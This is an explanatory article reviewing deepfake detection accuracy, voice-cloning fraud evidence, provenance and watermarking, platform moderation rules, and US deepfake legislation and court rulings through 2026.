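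The main evidence was the ASVspoof 2019 contest, where the best system made mistakes only 0.22% of the time, a co-organizer told Axios. That figure is an equal error rate. A detector gives each recording a score, and its operator chooses the score above which a recording counts as fake. Lowering this threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real recordings. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes missed equals the percentage of real recordings flagged. At that threshold, the best system missed about 2 in 1,000 fakes and wrongly flagged about 2 in 1,000 real recordings.

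Suppose a bank uses this detector on a million calls, of which 100 are fake.

- It flags 0.22% of the 999,900 real calls, which makes about 2,200 false alarms.
- It misses 0.22% of the 100 fakes, so it catches practically all of them.
- The bank now has about 2,300 alarms to investigate, and only one in 23 is a fake.

The bank could raise the threshold, but then more fakes would get through. The same detector would work well for a fact-checker with 1,000 doubtful recordings, half of them fake. It would catch about 499 of the 500 fakes and wrongly flag about one real recording.

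Most teams also did much worse than the winner. *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports an equal error rate of 1.86% for the runner-up, and very few of the 48 teams did better than 5%. At 5%, the bank would get about 50,000 false alarms and catch 95 fakes. The test was demanding in one respect, since 11 of the 13 voice generators in its final round were new to the detectors. But all the real speech came from one collection recorded under identical conditions, unlike a mixture of phone lines, background music and social media clips. One of the generators that were hard to stop used a component from speaker verification, the technology that banks use to recognize customers by voice.

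### Detectors on fakes in circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, much of it through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit checking service. The 56.5 hours of audio covered 42 languages. Three freely available audio detectors had scored almost perfectly on the ASVspoof 2019 recordings. The table gives their AUC, which is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real recording. Guessing would score 0.5.

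| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | 2024 recordings | 2024 recordings, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

Retraining the detectors on part of the new collection restored most of their lost performance, so they seem to have failed largely because their training data lacked current examples. Background music still lowered their accuracy by about 18%, and forgers often add music.

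Commercial detectors did better. The best one correctly classified 89% of the audio, compared with 78% for the best on video, which gives some support to Waddell's view that sound would be easier to defend. The labeling inflated the audio figure, though, because the researchers called a recording they couldn't trace fake only if it had audible flaws and at least two commercial detectors agreed. On the other hand, people tended to submit material they couldn't judge themselves, which made the collection harder to classify than ordinary traffic. The best audio detector's published scores imply that it flagged roughly 7% of real recordings as fake. At that rate, the bank would have around 70,000 false alarms and catch 84 of its 100 fakes.

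Detectors have improved since Waddell's reporting. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reported that more varied training data raised the share of fakes caught from one commercial voice generator, MiniMax, from 76% to 92%. That test contained only synthetic speech, so it doesn't measure how often the detector mistakes real speech for fake. By October 2026, 13 systems had scored above 95% on a public leaderboard, according to the sources cited in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from the top-ranked vendor. A different company had ranked first the month before.

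Other findings from 2026 are less encouraging:

- *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) pointed out that the standard tests contained no fakes from the newest voice generators. It added that most detectors need a complete recording, which is a handicap during a live call.
- *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cited audits in which deployed commercial tools also struggled with real political deepfakes.
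- In June, *DetectZoo* (2026) described the ASVspoof 2019 test as "largely saturated", since all six detectors it tried did very well there.
- In October, *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) still found that detectors with exceptional scores on one test often collapsed in harsher conditions.

Lyu said in January 2026 that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold", meaning that people could no longer tell a clone from a real voice, and that a few seconds of audio were enough for a convincing copy. Software can still detect differences that listeners miss, so his assessment doesn't by itself refute Waddell's forecast. But defenders have kept up only by constantly retraining their software, and none of these tests shows an error rate close to 0.22% on fakes in circulation.

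### Cloned voices and fraud

In July 2019 Waddell and Kingson reported that criminals had used AI to imitate the chief executives of three companies. In each case the supposed boss phoned a senior financial officer and asked for an urgent transfer. According to the article, the thieves took millions of dollars from each company.

Symantec's original claim was weaker. The BBC's *Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'*, which broke the story, called the audio "seemingly deepfaked". According to the NZ Herald, Symantec later declined to name the victims and put the losses in the millions in only one of the cases. The detection company Deeptrace wrote that nobody had provided "concrete evidence" that the audio in the reported fraud cases was synthetic, as quoted in *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket* (Croft, 2019).

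The best-known case of that year has the same weakness. In March 2019 the director of a British energy company sent €220,000 to Hungary on the orders of a caller who sounded like his German boss. A second request made him suspicious, so he phoned his boss, and the impostor called again while the two were talking. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, blamed voice-imitating software, but nobody had recorded the call, and a human mimic could have made it. Axios still treated the case as an established audio deepfake when it introduced Dessa's detector.

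A recording survives of a voicemail that an employee of a technology company received in June 2020 from someone claiming to be its chief executive. The employee didn't fall for it. The security firm Nisos investigated and, in *The Rise of Synthetic Audio Deepfakes* (2020), judged the voice synthetic because the speech was choppy and the background completely silent. One of its researchers told Vice that the forgers seemed to have chopped up individual words and pasted them together, which may not require AI (*Listen to This Deepfake Audio Impersonating a CEO in Brazen Fraud Attempt*). In July 2020, Bateman's *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* counted only a handful of documented cases and rated the financial threat as low. Experts disagreed sharply about how far the threat would grow.

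Voice-cloning fraud grew as the tools became cheap. In 2019 a data scientist told the BBC that training a good voice model cost thousands of pounds and typically required hours of clean speech. In March 2025 Consumer Reports found that four of six voice-cloning products had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had consented, and that four of the six were free, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*. Some large retailers now receive more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day, Lyu wrote. In January 2026 Biometric Update reported that a cloned voice had tricked a Swiss businessman into transferring millions.

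The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, first counted AI-related fraud separately in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land, it linked AI to 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses. Most of that money was lost to investment scams. iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* that businesses lost over $30 million to impostors who used AI-written emails or cloned voices. That is about 1% of the $3 billion that IC3 attributed to business email compromise, the wider class of fraud in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers. Victims lost over $5 million to scammers who cloned a relative's voice to beg for help.

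SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", since many victims never realize that AI was involved. Some victims may blame AI when a person imitated the voice, and nobody can tell without a recording. Waddell and Kingson were right that voice fraud was coming, but their three cases did not prove that it was already happening. The known losses are still small compared with those from ordinary fraud.

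### Provenance and watermarks

By July 2019 Axios was reporting that the people trying to detect fakes were losing and that experts regarded detection as a stopgap. "I don't believe forensics can work in the long run," said Pawel Korus, an engineering professor at New York University. He noted that cameras themselves were processing pictures in increasingly complicated ways, which makes it harder for a detector to tell real pictures from fake ones.

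The alternative was provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from. Three startups were trying to create that record at the moment of capture. Truepic was working with the chipmaker Qualcomm so phones would log photographs and videos as they took them. Amber sent an encrypted record of each file to a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, so viewers could check for later changes. Serelay saved about 100 readings from the phone's sensors, including location and air pressure, with each photograph. All three companies said widespread built-in verification was years away, and meanwhile they served insurers, body-camera makers and media companies.

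Sam Gregory of WITNESS objected that such a system would exclude people in the Global South, people with modified phones, and probably women and rural residents. Their genuine footage would lack the green checkmark, so viewers might come to distrust it. Others would have to reveal their location to get the checkmark, which could endanger someone filming the police. His objection becomes stronger as provenance records become more common, because once most files have one, officials can dismiss an activist's video for lacking it.

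The best-known successor is Content Credentials, a record attached to a file that can show when someone made and edited it and whether they used AI. Adobe, which launched the Content Authenticity Initiative behind it in 2019, compares the record to a nutrition label. In the Axios article *AI's detection gap opens new vulnerabilities*, an Adobe spokesman said the credentials "aren't meant to be a detection tool".

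An intact provenance record could show that a photograph supposedly taken after a chemical attack dates from before it, which no detector can do. But a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and a forger has no reason to attach one. Viewers would spot a slowed copy of a speech, like the Pelosi clip, only if they expected a record and noticed that it was missing. In 2026 Lyu was still writing that the defence "will depend" on secure provenance.

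Watermarks instead identify what is synthetic. In 2018, Farid suggested that Google's TensorFlow, the software behind the most popular deepfake program, could add an invisible signature to every image it helped create. Google's SynthID now does something similar for the output of Google's own AI models, adding a pattern that people don't notice but matching software can detect. The pattern is good evidence that a Google model made or altered the file, but its absence proves very little, because the file may come from a generator that adds no mark, or somebody may have damaged the pattern. Even where the law requires watermarks, criminals can choose tools without them.

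Labels based on such signals can mislead even when they work as designed. In July 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on real pictures they had only retouched.

None of this helps someone who answers the phone and hears a familiar voice. In 2020, Nisos advised hanging up and calling back on a known number. The energy company's director discovered the fraud that way, after he had sent the first payment. In 2025, McAfee's chief technology officer, Steve Grobman, recommended that families agree on a code word.

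## What platforms and lawmakers proposed

Detecting a fake doesn't settle what to do with it, and in June 2019 social media companies were reluctant to make that decision. Waddell reported in an Axios article on their defences that they had long insisted they weren't media companies and shouldn't rule on what is true. They relied instead on existing rules, such as those against nonconsensual pornography and election manipulation, and watched for networks of automated accounts. A doctored video could stay up if it broke none of those rules and wasn't linked to such a network.

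Danielle Citron called this a "cop-out" and wanted the companies to block dangerous edited videos more aggressively. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, suggested huge banners across manipulated videos and more checks on whether the person posting a clip had filmed it. Sam Gregory of WITNESS asked the companies to explain their decisions on individual videos and to coordinate with one another when a fake began to spread. Blocking and banners both require someone to decide that a video is misleading, a decision the companies were avoiding.

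### The Pelosi video as a test of the rules

Facebook left up the slowed video of Nancy Pelosi. It let outside fact-checkers judge the clip, then attached their note and showed the video to fewer people. Waddell wrote that this process was slow and that fact-checkers sometimes lacked the skill to assess manipulated video. Facebook hardly needed that skill for the Pelosi clip, though, because The Washington Post had exposed it on the first day. Facebook knew the video was doctored but had no rule requiring its removal. YouTube, which told Axios that it banned misleadingly edited videos, took the clip down.

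In May 2019 Axios attended a meeting at Facebook's headquarters where staff began to consider rules for manipulated media. The company announced the resulting policy in January 2020, and other Axios reporters covered it. According to Axios' *Facebook changing deepfake policies*, Facebook would remove a video if AI had altered it and it would probably mislead people into thinking someone had said words they never said. The policy exempted parody, as well as video edited only to omit or reorder words.

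A month later, Twitter announced a broader rule covering any media that someone had "significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated", including by cropping, dubbing or changing its speed. But Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* explained that Twitter expected to delete such material only if the person sharing it meant to deceive and it was likely to cause harm, such as violence or voter suppression. Axios' *Tech platforms struggle to police deepfakes* reported that Reddit and TikTok had also changed their rules in January. TikTok's new rules banned misinformation about elections and manipulated content meant to cause harm, but didn't define deepfakes.

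| Platform | Manipulated media it would remove | The slowed Pelosi video |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | AI-altered video that puts words in someone's mouth | Stays up, possibly with a fact-checkers' label |
| Twitter | Deceptive media of any kind, if likely to cause serious harm | Stays up with a label |
| Reddit | Deepfakes and other manipulated content presented to mislead | Comes down, if the poster meant to mislead |

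Facebook's rule therefore did not cover the best-known doctored video on its own site, the slowed-down clip of Pelosi. The rule would have allowed the clip even if someone had used a neural network to slow it down, because Pelosi had spoken every word in it. The exemption for omitted words might also have protected the other Pelosi video, a series of choppy cuts that Trump tweeted.

Twitter's rule suited the fakes in circulation better, but neither company's rule on manipulated media covered real footage with a false description. Hazel Baker, who ran Reuters' work on material from the public, told Axios that such footage made up 90% of the manipulated media her team saw online.

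Facebook defended labelling videos instead of removing them by arguing that a removed video would still be available elsewhere, without the warning. The industry later moved further towards labels. TikTok began requiring uploaders to disclose realistic AI-generated material in 2023, and YouTube did the same in 2024. Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in 2024 that it would label videos altered by AI and stop removing them solely for that reason. In January 2025 it said it would replace its American fact-checkers with notes written by users. X, formerly Twitter, kept a rule against deceptive media likely to cause harm but also relied heavily on users' notes. The companies had begun to ask how a video was made, which an uploader can answer, but they still mostly avoided ruling on whether it was true.

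The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes disclosure a legal duty. Companies that offer generative AI must add machine-readable marks to its output, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose that it is artificial. For obvious satire or fiction, a discreet notice is enough. The act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving older systems more time to add the marks. Private individuals who make deepfakes as a hobby do not have to disclose them, and the Pelosi video would again not be covered, because it was made without AI.

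The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep up* (2026) describes two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-generated images. Participants who also saw a warning label were less likely to believe the claims, but a label that only identified an image as AI-generated barely changed how willing people were to share it.

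### Sasse's bill and its critics

Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the first federal bill against deepfakes on 21 December 2018, the day before a government shutdown, and it expired at the end of the year. Waddell described its terms in Axios' *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019), the web version of his January article.

The text, U.S. Congress' *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018* (2018), defined a deepfake by its effect. Any recording counted if someone had created or altered it so that a reasonable observer would wrongly take it for an authentic record of what a person said or did. The definition did not mention AI. The bill made two acts criminal:

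- creating a deepfake in order to distribute it, with the intent that this would facilitate a crime or a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as defamation;
- distributing a recording with "actual knowledge" that it was a deepfake and with the same intent.

The maximum sentence was two years in prison, or ten if the deepfake could reasonably be expected to facilitate violence or affect government proceedings, an election or foreign relations.

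Waddell reported three objections. Citron thought the liability for distributors was too broad and might scare platforms into deleting anything reported as a deepfake, including legitimate posts. Mary Anne Franks had the opposite concern, that prosecutors could almost never prove a platform knew it was circulating a deepfake. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, worried that a federal crime would discourage protected speech such as parody.

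Waddell's summary made Citron's objection look stronger than the bill's text did. He wrote that distributors would be liable only if they knew they were distributing a deepfake, but he left out the second condition, that they intended to help someone commit a crime or tort. A platform that ignored a complaint out of laziness would have had no such intent. Still, another clause protected platforms that removed material in good faith, so the bill would not have penalized a cautious company for deleting too much.

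The omission also matters for Franks's point, because prosecutors would have had to prove intent as well as knowledge. The bill partly addressed Greene's concern by exempting anything the First Amendment protects. That exemption would have helped a parodist in court, but it might not have helped one who wanted to avoid a court case altogether.

### The measures of July 2019

There were more proposals by July, when Axios published *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes*. Hany Farid said lawmakers had written the proposals he had seen "really quickly" and without much thought about the technology.

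Virginia already banned sharing nude pictures without the subject's permission, and that month it extended the ban to digitally altered ones. New York had considered a much wider bill to ban knowingly making digital videos, photographs or audio of people without their consent. The bill had stalled for over a year while Hollywood studios complained that it was too broad. In 2020, New York passed a narrower law covering sexual deepfakes and digital replicas of dead performers.

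Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes. Texas made it a crime to create and circulate a deepfake video within 30 days of a vote in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. Waddell wrote that California's bill would also "criminalize" such videos within 60 days of a vote, but the San Francisco Chronicle (2019) reported that the version the governor signed in October had no criminal penalties. It let candidates sue and exempted recordings that carried a disclosure. The law was due to expire in 2023, but legislators later extended it to 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn* (2019) noted that a companion law on sexual deepfakes had no expiry date.

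In Congress, the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act would have required watermarks on AI-generated or altered material and let people sue whoever impersonated them. Citron doubted that disclosure would contain a fast-spreading fake. "People won't see the watermark," she said, adding that people believe sexual deepfakes even though they are fake. The bill died at the end of 2020, according to BillTrack50's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019), and attempts to revive it in 2021 and 2023 also failed.

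### Election laws in court

Most states have since followed California and Texas. The Kansas Press Association article cites a June 2026 count of 31 states with laws on election deepfakes. Of these, 28 require disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban some deepfakes even if they are labeled. The laws have many gaps. Louisiana's new law does not cover candidates for federal office. The Texas ban applies only in the last 30 days before a vote, so the Republican ad with an AI-generated James Talarico, released in March 2026, came too early to be covered for the November election. The ad's small "AI-generated" notice would also have made it harder to prove an intent to deceive.

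Courts have been a bigger obstacle. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down two California laws from 2024. One, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Citron had feared that Sasse's bill might have a similar effect. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) found that the law conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Waddell had put Section 230 at the root of the problem in October 2019.

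The other, AB 2839, let people sue over deceptive AI-generated election content and allowed satire only with a label. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025), Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found that the state had less restrictive ways to do it. He acknowledged the risks of deepfakes but wrote that California "cannot preemptively sterilize political content" (The Washington Times, 2025).

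In January 2026, Shanlyn Park, a federal judge in Hawaii, struck down a state law that banned certain deceptive, digitally made election ads unless they carried a disclaimer. The law covered ads that recklessly risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. On video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of Park's reasoning.

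1. The First Amendment protects much false speech. Defamation and fraud are exceptions, but they usually require actual harm, and Hawaii's law required only a risk of it.
2. The law restricted speech because of its content, so the state had to show that nothing less restrictive would work.
3. Hawaii could answer false ads with facts, teach people to recognise them or use its existing laws on defamation and election fraud. The state had not shown that these were inadequate.
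4. The law was also too vague, since speakers had to guess what an official would consider a risk.

The third step is the most debatable. Hawaii's expert said that deepfakes can spread too fast for a correction to catch up, and Citron had told Waddell something similar about the law. Education may also have a downside if it resembles the alarmist warnings that Ternovski and colleagues tested.

The plaintiff in Hawaii was The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and a satire site was also among the challengers to California's laws. Of the objections Waddell printed in January 2019, Greene's about parody has held up best in court.

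Other laws have survived so far, partly for procedural reasons. Minnesota makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake within 90 days of an election with the intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. In February 2026 a federal appeals court let the state keep enforcing its ban because a legislator had waited 16 months to ask for its suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In a separate suit by X, a judge in December 2025 dismissed the company's claim that Section 230 overrides the law but did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

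In September 2026 a judge stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against one political committee and the former legislator who coordinated its ads (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The order did not cover other advertisers. In Texas, a September 2019 newspaper commentary predicted that the state's deepfake law would fail in court (TribTalk, 2019, *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts*). A state appeals court struck down a neighbouring clause of the election code in 2023, but the deepfake ban was still among the three outright prohibitions counted in 2026.

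On the day of the 2026 midterms, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) argued in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that states had targeted the wrong thing. A narrow legal definition of AI lets a forger tell the same lie with another tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. Facebook's 2020 rule had the first weakness. Sasse's definition avoided both because it did not depend on the tool used. Citron and Franks told Axios in July 2019 that they were helping a member of the House draft a bill against digital impersonation in general. But a law that covers any tool must still distinguish lies from jokes, so it would not have prevented California's trouble with satirists.

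### The people most at risk

In the July 2019 article, Franks made a different complaint, that the election bills did nothing for the larger group most at risk, women put into pornographic deepfakes without their consent. The company Deeptrace soon reported that it had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, and that 96% of them were pornographic. One forged clip of a candidate could in theory matter more than thousands of obscure videos, but an election-changing deepfake was still only a prediction when pornographic ones already had victims.

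Waddell's coverage shared much of this political emphasis, and none of the known articles is mainly about sexual deepfakes. He did print Franks's criticism, near the end of an article that began with Congress and state legislatures. Deeptrace's count came out only in the autumn of 2019, shortly before his last pieces on the subject. By then, however, it was already known that pornographers had been the first to use deepfakes. Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes* had called them "early adopters of the technology".

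Lawmakers have since moved towards Franks's priorities. By August 2026, every state except Ohio and New Mexico had a law on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). Seventeen fewer states had a law on election deepfakes.

In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove these images and any copies within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Federal Trade Commission's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that victims can report platforms that fail to do so to the agency. In May, the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

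The act avoids the difficulty Franks saw in Sasse's bill. Nobody has to prove that a platform knew an image was fake, because the act also covers real images and a valid request is enough to start the deadline for removal. Citron's fear of over-removal applies more strongly than it did in 2018. A platform now has two days to decide and faces a regulator if it wrongly refuses, so deleting a doubtful picture is safer. This is a reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't show how many lawful posts have been removed.

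The DEFIANCE Act would let people shown in sexually explicit deepfakes sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the images without consent. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), they could seek $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with assault, stalking or harassment. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence. Lawmakers have here accepted Citron's 2019 argument that a disclosure does little for a woman whom people recognise in the picture.

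The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but the House had still not voted on 17 November, when Paris Hilton went to the Capitol to lobby for it. She said that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). That is nearly seven times as many as Deeptrace found for all people combined in 2019, although Deeptrace counted only videos. The campaign group Fight for the Future warned in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters would have to start again if the House did not vote before its December break.

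Minnesota has gone further and banned the tools that undress people in photographs. Only one of 198 legislators voted against the ban, which took effect in August 2026. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop it. A judge twice refused to suspend the law, the second time partly because xAI had waited so long to sue (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). Masnick (2026) condemns such apps but considers the ban "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California, whose election laws had restricted political speech.
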